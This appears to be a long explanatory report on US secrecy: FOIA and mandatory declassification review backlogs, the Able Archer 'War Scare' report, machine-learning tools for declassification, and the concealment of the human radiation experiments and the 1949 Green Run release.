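Federal agencies received a record 1,707,197 FOIA requests in fiscal year 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). They ended the year with 339,671 requests still open past the legal time limit, 27 percent more than a year earlier. Simple requests took 49 days on average, up from 23 in 2015. Three quarters of complex requests, which may need several searches or another agency's opinion, took 100 days or less, and about 2 percent took more than 400.

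These figures cover only finished requests, so a request that has been waiting for 20 years doesn't affect the average until the agency closes it. They also provide little information about secrets. The Department of Homeland Security received 60 percent of all requests, and Exemption 1 made up only 0.21 percent of the exemptions that agencies cited. Exemption 3 made up another 7 percent, but many of the statutes it covers have nothing to do with national security.

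Several agencies with large classified holdings fell further behind on FOIA requests during the year. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reports that the Pentagon's backlog grew by 42 percent and the State Department's rose from more than 21,000 requests to more than 27,000. OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) found that 25 large agencies lost 16 percent of their full-time FOIA staff.

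The Energy Department's backlog rose from 1,629 to 2,277. In August 2025 the department had announced a plan to shorten the queue, according to Federal News Network's news roundup *Veterans Affairs sets new record for disability and pension claims processing* (2025). It would close any request filed before October 1, 2024, unless the requester emailed to say they were still interested. This could reduce the backlog without releasing any records, and it could hurt the people who had already waited longest.

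Appeals are also slow. Agencies took an average of 94 days to decide an appeal in fiscal 2025, and the Pentagon took 195. The backlog of appeals more than doubled, to 11,652. In December 2021 the National Security Archive sued the Pentagon over 51 undecided appeals. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2021) says 25 of them had been pending for more than ten years. The Archive could have sued much sooner, but few requesters can afford a lawsuit every time an agency misses a deadline.

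### Mandatory declassification review

An MDR request must describe a particular classified document specifically enough for the agency to find it with reasonable effort. A title and date, or a folder number from an archive, will usually be enough. The villager's request for anything about chemicals near the range would probably be too broad.

The executive order, as published on govinfo, excludes from MDR operational files that Congress has exempted from FOIA searches, information involved in a pending lawsuit, and the records of the current president's staff. MDR doesn't cover Restricted Data either. If an agency reviewed the same information within the past two years, it can send the earlier decision instead of reviewing it again. Intelligence agencies accept requests only from American citizens and permanent residents.

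The agency has one year to give a first answer. If it refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency, which then has 180 days to decide. After a final refusal, or if the agency misses either deadline, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP).

Missing a deadline hurts the requester more than the agency. One man appealed to the FBI on August 24, 2021, and the FBI did not answer in time. In December 2023 he turned to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (2023), which rejected his case because he should have written within 60 days of the FBI's missed deadline, or by April 2022.

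Only the agency can appeal a panel decision to the President. The order makes the panel's decisions discretionary, so a requester can't ask a court to overturn them. But she can later file a FOIA request for the same document and sue over that request.

The panel decided 14 MDR appeals in fiscal 2024 and closed another 44 without a decision, because they didn't qualify or the requester had withdrawn them. It received 34 new appeals and had about 1,200 waiting, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). At that rate the queue would shrink by 24 a year and take about 50 years to clear.

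The Information Security Oversight Office said in August 2026 that more than half of the cases waiting before the panel are there because an agency missed a deadline, and that many never received even a first decision. Under new procedures, the panel can vote to send such cases back to the agency. An agency that ignored a request for a year then gets another year, and one that ignored an appeal gets another 180 days. Some requesters may get an answer sooner this way than by waiting for the panel, but the office's notice sets no penalty for agencies that miss the second deadline.

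The same notice requires agencies to rewrite their classification guides to match the panel's decisions. This could matter more than the appeals because each guide governs so many documents. But Thomas Blanton of the National Security Archive told Congress in 2016 that he had seen little evidence of agencies learning from the panel.

### What the panel's reversals measure

Blanton (2016) reported that the panel had overruled agencies in favor of requesters more than 70 percent of the time, and counted this as hard evidence of overclassification. The fiscal 2024 results look similar. Of 33 documents, the panel released 20 in full and 6 in part, and withheld 7. The result is less clear by page count, because the documents released in full made up only 140 of the 436 pages. Those released in part made up 258, and the totals don't show how much of those 258 pages was released.

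The 70 percent figure also can't be applied to classified documents in general, because people choose which refusals to appeal. Suppose an agency refuses to release 1,000 documents, and 50 of those refusals are wrong. Researchers who know the subject appeal 20 refusals, including 15 of the wrong ones, and the panel corrects all 15. The panel has then reversed 75 percent of the refusals it reviewed, although only 5 percent of the agency's refusals were wrong.

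LLRX's *Unlocking History*, an article on a legal research website, found that a small number of expert researchers file most appeals, so the panel's decisions may overstate how often agencies wrongly withhold records. Delay may add to this, because a secret may have been worth keeping when the agency refused to release it but not when the panel considers it ten years later. The decisions could also understate the problem, since nobody appeals over documents they have never heard of, and those may include some of the worst decisions. The panel's record is good evidence that agencies often cling to old secrets after experts challenge them, but it can't give a rate for the whole system.

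### Choosing a route

| | FOIA | MDR |
|---|---|---|
| What one can request | Agency records on a subject, classified or not | A specific classified document |
| First answer due | 20 working days, or 30 in unusual circumstances | One year |
| Agency appeal due | 20 working days | 180 days |
| Final decision | A federal court | ISCAP, unless the President changes it |
| Main cost | Small fees, but a lawsuit is expensive | Years of waiting, but no lawsuit |
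| Likely result | Partial release, though most requests don't involve secrets | No government-wide figure for agencies; good odds at ISCAP |

FOIA fees are seldom an obstacle. Journalists and scholars pay only for copying, and an agency must reduce or waive the fee when disclosure would contribute significantly to public understanding of the government. In fiscal 2025, agencies collected about $2.5 million in fees, or roughly $1.50 per request received.

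FOIA is the better choice for someone who knows the subject but not the document, who wants the unclassified parts of a secret file, or who needs an answer quickly and can sue. It is the obvious choice for the villagers. MDR suits a historian who has found a withdrawal slip in an archive box, or a copy with half the page blacked out, and wants people outside the agency to decide whether the secrecy is still justified, which a judge who defers to the agency is unlikely to do.

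MDR can be quick when the request is narrow. In August 2019 The Black Vault, a website that publishes government records, requested a new review of a CIA article from about 1996 that the agency had already released with many redactions. The Black Vault's *The 1983 War Scare in US-Soviet Relations* shows that the agency answered the following March and released one more paragraph.

### The "War Scare" report, 2004 to 2015

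The article was about Able Archer 83, a 1983 NATO exercise in which commanders rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and about Soviet leaders' fear of attack at the time. The attempt to obtain a more important report on the same subject took much longer.

In January 1989 Leonard Perroots, an Air Force general who had been an intelligence chief in Europe during the Able Archer exercise, wrote a classified letter complaining that the government had not taken the Soviet war scare seriously enough. The National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare “Potentially Disastrous”* traces how his letter prompted an investigation by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board's Top Secret 1990 report concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

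According to Blanton, researchers who want records from a presidential library often have to file a FOIA request to have the files opened, then an MDR request for each document the library withholds. The National Security Archive first requested the report in 2004. In March 2009, archivists at the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library processed a FOIA file containing the report, but every document in the file was still classified. The report also got stuck in referral between agencies until ISCAP intervened.

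On October 24, 2015, the National Security Archive published a 25-year-old report on the Soviet war scare and the Able Archer exercise, which had taken place 32 years earlier. The Archive's *Able Archer and Soviet War Scare, 1983* (2015) calls the release the end of a 12-year fight, although a request made in 2004 would make it about 11.

Under the 25-year rule, a record from 1990 was due for automatic declassification on December 31, 2015, so the Archive nominally gained 68 days. The real gain was probably much larger, because agencies that had resisted for more than a decade were unlikely to let the report out without trying to exempt it.

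FOIA requests produced less on the same subject. The National Security Archive reported that the National Security Agency answered one request by releasing a "declassified" Wikipedia entry, and the Air Force cited all nine possible grounds for keeping parts of a thirty-year-old report secret.

In 2021 the Archive also filed a FOIA request with the CIA for Perroots's letter. The CIA refused, and in 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal, although the State Department had published nearly all of the letter in its official history of American foreign policy. Because of the lawsuit, the department then reissued that volume without war scare records it had already declassified and published. The National Security Archive says this is the first known case of its kind. The Archive still had copies of the records and put them online.

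### Whether asking is faster than waiting

Requests can get records released sooner than the 25-year rule would, as nominally happened with the "War Scare" report, but they can also take nearly as long as the rule itself. In 1994 a researcher at the National Security Archive (2016) asked the National Archives for State Department files about nuclear relations with Britain. The answer came 22 years later, and the CIA withheld one document from 1958 in full. The Black Vault waited 17 years for a decision on a report from 1981, and the government then refused to release any of the report's 80 pages. The Star Tribune described an August 1993 request for military memos from 1968. The request was still open after more than 20 years, though the National Archives had processed all but 600 of the 12,360 pages.

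ISCAP can be just as slow. In fiscal 2024 it decided a 2014 appeal about American involvement in Laos in 1961 and released every document in full, when the papers were more than 60 years old. The Information Security Oversight Office reports that ISCAP released a document in appeal 2019-056 in March 2026, which means the requester had waited about seven years at the panel alone.

People publicize their worst waits, so these cases aren't typical. The Justice Department's averages aren't typical of requests for secrets either, and no published figure separates those out. The slow cases all involved records that were already old and had stayed secret past the normal deadlines, often because an agency badly wanted to withhold them.

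A request can bring review forward by more years when the secret is new. If the villager filed an MDR request for the seeker flaw in June 2026, the agency's deadlines could run out by the end of 2027. Even if ISCAP then took ten years, she would have its decision in 2037, 14 years before the flaw is due for release. But the panel would only decide whether the flaw still needed protection, and it would probably say yes if the interceptor were still in service.

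### Programs that no one can name

Both routes require the requester to know roughly what to ask for. The villagers could ask about their water because they could taste it. But if they asked for records of any secret program that might harm them, the agency wouldn't know where to look, and agencies don't publish lists of their secret programs.

A broad request may also fail without anyone lying. If the missile belonged to a special access program, the Air Force's FOIA officer might not be among the few people allowed to know about it. He would search the files he could see and report that he had found nothing. Agencies reported finding no records for almost 30 percent of the requests they closed in fiscal 2025. Most of those answers were probably correct, but requesters have little way to tell which ones.

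For a few records, the law lets agencies do more than refuse to confirm or deny that the records exist. When the existence of certain FBI files on foreign intelligence, counterintelligence or international terrorism is classified, the bureau may treat them as if FOIA did not apply to them. The Department of Justice reports that agencies used this and two similar exclusions for law enforcement 75 times in fiscal 2025, but it does not say how many of those cases involved intelligence.

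The first clue therefore usually has to come from somewhere else, such as a leak, a memoir, a court case or a cluster of illnesses. The National Security Archive could ask for the "War Scare" report in 2004 because people outside the government already knew about the scare and were arguing over how dangerous it had been.

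## Digital records and the declassification backlog

Someone usually has to read a record for secrets before it can be released, whether it comes up because of a request or a deadline, and few people do this work. In fiscal 2024 agencies had the equivalent of 1,384 full-time declassification employees, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. Of these, 539 worked on FOIA requests, 97 on mandatory declassification review, and 390 on automatic declassification.

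### The paper that remains

The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy gave its figure of more than 1.5 billion old pages in 1997. *The Declassification System*, a chapter of the Public Interest Declassification Board's 2012 report, gave a figure of about 400 million pages for the National Archives. In August 2026 an Air Force notice put the Pentagon's hard-copy backlog at about 140 million pages, ExecutiveGov reports. These figures don't show a trend, because the first covers the whole government, the second only the National Archives, and the third only the Pentagon.

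A declassification review may achieve little, as the backlog of 400 million pages shows. President Obama wanted the backlog gone by the end of 2013, and the new National Declassification Center was going through 30,000 to 50,000 pages a day, according to Federal News Network. The Federation of American Scientists' *Instead of Ramping Up, Declassification Activity Slowed in 2011* predicted that the effort would fail, since agencies had reviewed only 52.8 million pages that year. The Federation withdrew the prediction a day later in *Declassification of the Historical Backlog*, after an Archives official explained that agencies had, at least in theory, already reviewed most of the backlog once.

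By 2015 the Center had reviewed 352 million pages, but Unredacted (2015) found that archivists had yet to box and process 222 million of them. Of the other 130 million, the Center had declassified 77 million and returned 53 million to secure storage to await another review. So at most 22 percent of the reviewed pages were ready for readers. The pace may have slowed since then. Casepoint, a software vendor, says the Center reported releasing close to 1.5 million pages in the first three quarters of 2025.

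The Kyl-Lott Amendment of 1998 requires an additional review for nuclear secrets. A specially trained reviewer must go through a series of files page by page unless the agency certifies that the series is "highly unlikely" to contain such secrets.

A rough estimate shows how long the Pentagon's paper would take. The board's 2012 chapter assumed that one employee could review ten four-drawer filing cabinets a year. It equated a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) with 20 million cabinets, and an endnote from the Public Interest Declassification Board implies that a petabyte holds about 112 billion pages. That works out to 5,600 pages per cabinet and 56,000 per employee per year, or 224 on each of 250 working days. If all 140 million pages need review and all 390 employees drop everything else:

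390 × 224 = 87,360 pages a day

140,000,000 ÷ 87,360 ≈ 1,603 working days, or 6.4 years

The daily rate is the weakest part of this estimate. At 1,000 pages a day, the job would take about 1.4 years. But the 390 employees work for the whole government and already have each year's newly due records to review. If they could spare a tenth of their time for the Pentagon's paper, they would need 64 years at the slower rate. Even so, a few hundred extra people could finish the job, because the number of old paper files will eventually stop growing.

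### Why digital files are harder

Digital records don't have that limit. According to the board's 2012 chapter, one intelligence agency was accumulating about a petabyte of classified data every 18 months. The board calculated that reviewing a petabyte a year by hand would take two million employees. Keeping pace with that agency would take about 1.3 million, which is also impractical.

The board also reported in 2012 that presidential libraries held at least five billion pages of digital information in need of review. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *A Vision for the Digital Age* (2020) showed how quickly the libraries' collections had grown. The George H. W. Bush library had less than 2 terabytes of digital material (a terabyte is a thousand gigabytes), Clinton's had 4, George W. Bush's had 80 and Obama's had 250. These totals include unclassified records, and they don't convert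 neatly into pages because much of the later material is video, websites and social media. A State Department official expected 12 million classified emails from 2018 to need review, Government Executive (2023) reported. Those emails will reach the 25-year deadline at the end of 2043.

Email gives reviewers more to read because people keep so many copies. Suppose ten Air Force employees discuss the seeker flaw in the invented missile case. Each sends one message to all the others, and every reply includes the earlier messages below it. The ten messages then contain 55 blocks of text (1 + 2 + ... + 10). If everyone keeps the whole exchange, the ten mailboxes hold 550 blocks, although the group wrote only ten. Reviewers working page by page would read many of these repeatedly and could black out different parts of the same message in different copies, as one reviewer did with the White House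 email that Blanton showed Congress.

Software can easily find exact copies of a record, but drafts are harder. An early draft of a crash report might include a sentence about a village's wells that a general's staff later removed. A reviewer who treated the draft as a duplicate of the final report would miss that sentence, which the villagers need. If the staff had removed a secret instead, the reviewer would miss the secret.

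One exchange may contain information from several agencies. The 2012 chapter found that agencies rarely shared their classification and declassification guides because they feared losing control of their information. An Air Force reviewer may therefore fail to recognize an unmarked CIA secret. If someone does spot it, the whole file may have to go to the CIA.

Some files are difficult to open. The board describes a person who puts an old Macintosh floppy disk into a PC, gets an error and throws the disk away, although its files are intact. Agencies kept poor records of early file formats, and reviewers cannot clear a document for release until they can read it.

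Another obstacle is that many classified networks don't connect to each other. In 2020 the Public Interest Declassification Board said that the National Archives could not manage "any volume of classified electronic records" and asked for secure links between all the agencies that hold them. The problem remained in April 2025, when officials reviewing records of unidentified objects in American airspace discussed with the board their need for a secure shared system.

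### A test on diplomatic cables

The State Department has the best public evidence on whether software can do some declassification review. The department began with cables, the formal messages between Washington and its embassies, because they have a uniform structure and people had already reviewed many of them. Staff trained a machine-learning model on reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 to 1997. According to Federal News Network, developing and training the model cost about $400,000.

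The method works only if classification follows patterns. Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) had earlier found such patterns in nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s, where those about international negotiations, military operations and high-level communications were more likely to be classified. But a model that matches such patterns "does not actually understand the information", as the American Historical Association put it.

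*Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) describes how the department used the model on cables from 1998. The model gave each cable a score from 0 to 1, with scores near 0 for cables resembling those reviewers had declassified and scores near 1 for cables resembling those they had kept secret. The software sorted cables below 0.10 for declassification and cables above 0.90 for continued secrecy, and people read the rest.

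At first the model made confident predictions for about 61 percent of the cables. Reviewers checked a small sample of those cables, staff retrained the model on the results, and the share rose to about 92 percent. Reviewers then checked a second sample.

| Check | The model's recommendation | Cables checked | Reviewers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Declassify | 1,587 | 99.9% |
| First | Keep secret | 1,427 | 86.9% |
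| Second | Declassify | 2,037 | 99.5% |
| Second | Keep secret | 405 | 58.1% |

People had to read only 20 percent of the 1998 cables, and the review took 20 weeks. By June 2024 the model had processed 450,000 cables, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024), and the department had begun publishing declassified cables online.

The overall accuracy figure is less impressive than it sounds. In 2023 the department said the model was as accurate as its human reviewers 97 to 99 percent of the time, which the National Security Archive (2023) welcomed as good news. But the department declassified 98 percent of the 1998 cables, so a program that declassified every cable would have been right about 98 percent of the time without doing the hard part, which is finding the 2 percent that the department did not declassify.

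The second check allows a rough estimate of how many cables the model missed that reviewers would have kept secret. For every 1,000 cables, the department declassified about 800 on the model's recommendation alone, not counting the samples. If reviewers would have disagreed about 0.5 percent of them, they would have kept four secret. The department kept 20 per 1,000 secret, so for every five cables it withheld, it may have released about one that reviewers would have withheld. This estimate depends on only about ten disagreements in the sample, and the reviewers may have been wrong in some of those.

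Reviewers certainly made mistakes elsewhere. Stehle and colleagues attribute the 58.1 percent figure to reviewers misreading the declassification guidance, which the department then explained again. The percentages in the table therefore measure agreement between a model and fallible reviewers, and a low figure doesn't show whether the model or the reviewers were wrong.

The results also come from an unusually easy case, because the department cleared only its own information and cables have a more uniform structure than emails. Other agencies could still delay a cable's release. Government Executive cautioned that the method might not work well for other kinds of records.

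### Two kinds of mistake

Reviewers can mistakenly release a secret or withhold something harmless. Most agencies worry far more about releasing a secret, because it can't be undone and is more likely to bring blame.

The two mistakes can be compared with a little arithmetic. Let *s* be the chance that a page contains a real secret, *M* the harm from releasing a secret, and *W* the harm from withholding a harmless page. Withholding the page does less expected harm when

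*s* × *M* > (1 − *s*) × *W*

If releasing a secret by mistake is nine times as harmful as withholding a page needlessly, a reviewer should withhold any page with more than a 10 percent chance of containing a secret. If it is 99 times as harmful, the cutoff falls to 1 percent. The board's 2012 chapter described agencies that accepted no risk, which lowers the cutoff to zero and means a reviewer could never release a page that might contain a secret, however badly the people affected needed it.

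An agency that uses software has to write down its cutoff, so an inspector can at least ask why it chose that number. The State Department's cutoffs were symmetrical, but reviewers read every cable the model marked to stay secret and only a sample of those it marked for declassification. This reversed the usual caution, but it was sensible because the first group was small and the model was much less reliable there. An agency whose old files are half secret would save less labor this way, and a similar error rate among its released files could do more damage.

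A model trained on reviewers' past decisions can also reproduce their errors. The board found that reviewers routinely exempted information without considering whether its release would do harm. A model that copied their decisions would repeat this error at great speed, and would still score well on an accuracy test that compared it with the same reviewers.

AI could also lead FOIA offices to redact too much. Engadget's *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents* reports that Customs and Border Protection will use Google's software to recommend redactions. The Department of Homeland Security expected to use AI for documents in 100,000 to 140,000 requests. Employees will review the recommendations, but they may find it easier to accept a suggested redaction than to defend removing it. A FOIA expert at the University of Florida warned that such software could become "a very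 powerful tool for secrecy".

### Software that gives its reasons

The University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), which is working on declassification for the Pentagon, has tried to make the software's decisions explainable. The lab builds a separate model for each rule in a declassification guide. If one rule is wrong, staff can correct it without replacing the rest.

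Slides from the Department of Defense (2024) show the planned order of review:

1. Check the document's markings, including those for nuclear secrets.
2. Look for other agencies' information.
3. Look for nuclear or intelligence secrets that nobody marked.
4. Apply the simple exemptions automatically, for example by searching for keywords.
5. Show a human reviewer the passages that require judgment, with the surrounding text.

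In a demonstration using unclassified records of the Vietnam War, one rule searched for mentions of Agent Orange or napalm. A reviewer could hold the cursor over a highlighted phrase to see why the software had flagged it. The hard part is interpreting a word from its context. J.D. Smith, who runs the Pentagon's records and declassification division, gave the example of "kiloton", which may describe a nuclear weapon in a military document and a shipment of grain in an agricultural one. He called the new models' ability to tell such uses apart a "big breakthrough", according to Federal News Network's *DoD study sees ‘big breakthrough’ with using AI for declassification* (2024).

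Rules written this way repeat any flaws in the guides they are based on, and some of those guides are poor. The models also need examples from every agency whose secrets they must recognize. A proposed trial with the Energy Department would require programmers with security clearances, a classified computer system, reviewers from both departments and the Energy Department's guides, according to the Pentagon's slides. Congress has told the federal chief information officer to study shared technology for this work, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Public Meeting Highlights Artificial Intelligence (AI) Applications for Modernizing Declassification* (2024).

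In May 2025 ARLIS told the board that it was testing models on real data. At the same meeting the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency described how it had tagged the contents of its single classification guide so that employees could search them online. In July the CIA demonstrated several tools for speeding up declassification and release. The board's report on these meetings gives no error rates, so outsiders can't compare any of the tools with the State Department's model.

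### The Pentagon's order of October 2026

The newest project is meant to improve classification from the start. On August 28, 2026, the Air Force asked companies for ideas about an Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), giving them one week to reply, according to IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*. On October 5, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg put the Air Force secretary in charge of a pilot. A limited version is due within 180 days, by early April 2027, and the whole department will use it if it meets its goals.

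In 2012, the Public Interest Declassification Board described a plan in which software would suggest a classification level, and an official who disagreed could send the question to specialists. The system would then apply their answer to comparable information in all records, old and new.

If ACME works like that, it could correct one bad decision in thousands of documents at once. In the missile case, a ruling that the seeker flaw no longer needed protection would reach the budget analyst's memo and every forwarded copy. But the software would spread a bad ruling just as efficiently. The analyst would also have even less reason to question a marking that her computer suggested.

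The public may not gain much from ACME soon. The Air Force wants it to move data faster to its own forces, and Feinberg complained that poor classification traps data inside parts of the department. Better sharing among cleared people would not by itself make any of that data public. The first records that officials mark with ACME in 2027 would not be automatically declassified until the end of 2052 if they stay secret for the full 25 years.

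## The human radiation experiments

In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, took over the nuclear weapons program from the Army and inherited reports on hospital patients whom doctors had injected with plutonium. AEC officials kept the reports secret mainly because they feared lawsuits and bad publicity, and that year they put this reason in writing, which officials rarely do.

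The fullest account is the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report*, published in October 1995. President Clinton had set up the Committee, chaired by Ruth Faden of Johns Hopkins University, in January 1994 to find out what the government had done and whether it had been ethical.

### Eighteen patients

In August 1944 Don Mastick, a 23-year-old chemist at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, was handling a glass vial that held 10 milligrams of plutonium, the laboratory's entire supply. The vial burst and some of the solution went into his mouth. Louis Hempelmann, the laboratory's health director, pumped his stomach but couldn't tell how much plutonium was still in his body. Hempelmann had reason to worry. Hundreds of people would soon be producing plutonium in bulk, and workers who licked their brushes while painting watch dials with radium had developed a gruesome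 disease of the jaw and, in some cases, bone cancer.

A laboratory can measure the plutonium in a worker's urine. To work out how much remains in the body, it has to know what share of it a person excretes in a day:

plutonium in the body ≈ plutonium excreted in a day ÷ share excreted per day

If the share were 0.01 percent, a daily sample containing 0.0001 micrograms would mean the worker was carrying about 1 microgram, then the limit at Los Alamos. Researchers had estimated the share from animals. In March 1945 those estimates suggested that some workers were close to the limit or over it, and Hempelmann recommended injecting a hospital patient with a known dose to measure the share in a human. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, endorsed the plan, though he had earlier said he would rather any such experiments took place somewhere else.

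The first injection was on April 10, 1945, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Human Plutonium Injection Experiments*. The patient was Ebb Cade, an apparently healthy man in his early fifties who was in the hospital at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. By July 1947 doctors had injected 17 more people. The Advisory Committee pieced together what each group had probably heard about it:

| Place | Patients | What the doctors probably told them |
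|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 1 | Nothing; a doctor who said he gave the injection also said he had no consent |
| University of Rochester | 11 | Nothing about an experiment |
| University of Chicago | 3 | That the substance "was not necessarily for the benefit of the patients" but might help others |
| University of California | 3 | That it resembled substances used to control growth, or in some cases perhaps nothing |

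The wording used at Chicago was also misleading, since "not necessarily" implies some chance of benefit and there was none. In 1974 AEC investigators examined the charts of 16 of the 18 patients; the other two charts had been lost or destroyed. They found evidence of consent in one chart, which belonged to the only patient injected after the AEC began requiring documented consent in April 1947.

The doctors expected no immediate illness from such small doses, and apparently none followed, but they thought plutonium might cause cancer ten or twenty years later. At Chicago, where the doses were highest, they chose dying patients who would not live that long. At Rochester most of the patients had serious chronic illnesses, but the doctors were poor judges of how long they would live. One patient with an adrenal disease lived until 1984, and another with a connective tissue disease lived until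 1975. A third had symptoms of poor nutrition, which rest and a proper diet seem to have relieved. One of the California patients was a boy who had come from Australia for treatment of a rare bone disease.

Moss and Eckhardt explain in *The Human Plutonium Injection Experiments*, a Los Alamos history, that the research gave the laboratory a way to decide when to take a worker off the job. The Advisory Committee agreed that workers still benefit from the results. But the doctors could have obtained these results without deceiving anyone. Rochester also gave polonium, another radioactive metal, to five patients who reportedly volunteered after hearing about "the general problem", so a doctor could evidently ask for consent without naming a secret substance.

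### "A devastating lawsuit"

During the war, secrecy about the injections had a security purpose, because even the word "plutonium" was classified. By the end of 1946, that purpose had largely gone. That December, Hymer Friedell, an Army doctor who had helped plan the experiments, recommended declassifying a report on two of the Chicago patients. He said the report would reveal nothing beyond what the current declassification guide allowed.

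On February 28, 1947, an Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) declassification officer refused to release a report on experiments in which doctors gave people plutonium. According to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *The AEC's Reaction*, the officer called the report "the most dangerous" because it described experiments on people in a coldly scientific manner. He thought the experimenters and the government were open to "a devastating lawsuit" unless someone had the right consent papers. The AEC's medical division sided with the public relations staff, and the AEC reclassified the report at the end of March. In July, two division heads at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago said that releasing it would not harm the national interest. The AEC refused again because the doctors had not given the plutonium as treatment.

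In a memorandum from the same year, the AEC applied the policy to every experiment on people. According to Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994), the agency asked staff not to release any document about these experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and told them to classify such documents as secret.

The medical division also gave the reason that scientists outside the AEC didn't need the Chicago report because they couldn't get plutonium. This shows that publication would have done little good for science, but not that it would have damaged national security. Today's ban on classifying information to prevent embarrassment would plainly cover the memorandum, but a ban might not have been enough. Presidents have limited classification to national security since 1951, yet the Advisory Committee found that officials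 reportedly still cited bad publicity in the early 1970s as a reason to withhold details of the injections.

In 1947 Carroll Wilson, the AEC's general manager, wrote two letters setting rules for future experiments. Each experiment had to offer some hope of benefiting the patient, and by November he was also asking for "informed consent in writing". The AEC used the same rules to decide which old experiments it could declassify. Those that broke the rules stayed secret, so the public was less likely to hear about an experiment if the doctors had treated the patient badly.

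The rules hardly circulated, even among the AEC's own researchers. Between 1953 and 1957, Massachusetts General Hospital and the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory injected uranium into 11 patients with terminal conditions. At least three had kidney damage when they died. One investigator testified in 1995 that his practice was to tell patients everything he knew, but one of the 11 had arrived unconscious and nobody ever learned his name. Researchers who had read Wilson's letters might not have injected him.

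### The release at Hanford

The AEC also had secrets with a better security justification. On December 2, 1949, the AEC and the Air Force deliberately released radioactive material into the air from the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State, in a test called the Green Run. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993) put the total at almost 28,000 curies, a unit of radioactivity, and reported that Hanford had deliberately relaxed some safety procedures. The test was Hanford's largest single release of iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland. The National Park Service's *The Green Run* reports that the material settled on plants from Kettle Falls in northern Washington to Klamath Falls in southern Oregon.

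The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb that August. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *What We Now Know* explains that the Air Force, which had to detect Soviet nuclear activity from far away, wanted to practice on an American plant. Announcing the American test could have revealed to Moscow what the Americans were learning to look for.

That is a much stronger reason for secrecy than fear of a lawsuit, but it applies to the purpose of the test, and the people downwind mainly needed to know about the iodine. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity in about eight days, so families could have avoided much of the exposure by not drinking fresh local milk for a few weeks. The AEC could have warned them without mentioning the Soviet Union. An unexplained warning about milk would have raised questions, and officials may have decided that they couldn't risk any. The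 case for silence was far weaker by 1959 or 1969, when the iodine had long decayed but people with thyroid disease could still have told their doctors about the exposure. The Advisory Committee found that officials who had good reason to classify something often gave too little thought to when that reason would end.

The government could secretly release radiation again, at least in theory. Environmental law now generally requires it to review a planned release and invite public comment, but the Advisory Committee warned that secrecy can undermine both steps.

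### How the experiments came out

In 1950 scientists at Los Alamos and Rochester finished a full report on the plutonium injections, and the AEC marked it Confidential. In 1971 the scientist Patricia Durbin persuaded officials to downgrade it to "Official Use Only", which let them give it to someone who asked. Durbin also discovered that some of the patients were still alive.

Argonne then set out to study the survivors and exhume the dead. In 1973 two surviving patients gave samples without learning why the scientists wanted them. AEC officials falsely told relatives of the dead and the doctor of one survivor, Elmer Allen, that the study concerned past medical treatment. In 1974 the AEC investigated its own conduct and concluded that the survivors had not given informed consent to this study either, so by then the government knew what it had done in the 1940s and that it was still deceiving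 people about it.

The next disclosures came in 1986. In February the Department of Energy, which had inherited the AEC's weapons work, answered requests from activists by releasing 19,000 pages on Hanford's early years. According to the Advisory Committee, reporters and citizens found references to the Green Run in them. In October Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, sent the Energy Secretary *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs* (1986), a staff report from the House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power based on the department's own documents. The report described about three decades of experiments on at least 695 people, including the plutonium patients and prisoners whose testicles researchers had irradiated.

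The report had little effect. In February 1987 the department replied that it had no scientific reason to expect harm to anyone it wasn't already monitoring, so it saw no need for follow-up studies or compensation. Critics, Markey among them, suspected that the Reagan administration did not want trouble for its nuclear buildup. The public still knew most of the patients only by code numbers, which may also have mattered.

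In November 1993 Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the *Albuquerque Tribune*, published a series that named some of the plutonium patients and told their stories. It later won a Pulitzer Prize. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary's staff had been reviewing old nuclear files for release since May, but the experiments were added to the review only when an aide told her the articles were coming. On December 7 she acknowledged the experiments at a press conference and promised to release the records. Soon afterwards she said some compensation seemed appropriate for people the government had wronged. A telephone line for people who thought they had been subjects received as many as 700 calls an hour.

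The Advisory Committee started work the following April and collected hundreds of thousands of pages. On October 3, 1995, less than two years after the government decided to investigate, Clinton accepted the committee's report and apologized on the government's behalf.

### Published, but not to the patients

Classification explains only part of the 50-year silence about these experiments. The Advisory Committee found that since about 1950 the government has very rarely classified the existence of research on people. Doctors published many of the radiation experiments in medical journals. At Oak Ridge, for instance, researchers exposed nearly 200 cancer patients to whole-body radiation and reported results in military medical publications, where few cancer specialists would have seen them.

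Even the plutonium injections appeared in published work. According to notes to the Advisory Committee's report, a 1951 volume of the public history of the wartime bomb project included a paper based on one of the Chicago reports, and a Los Alamos scientist briefly mentioned 15 of the patients at an unclassified conference in 1956. A 1962 article by Los Alamos scientists, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, described the subjects as "a limited number of terminal patients", but at least two of them were still alive ten years later.

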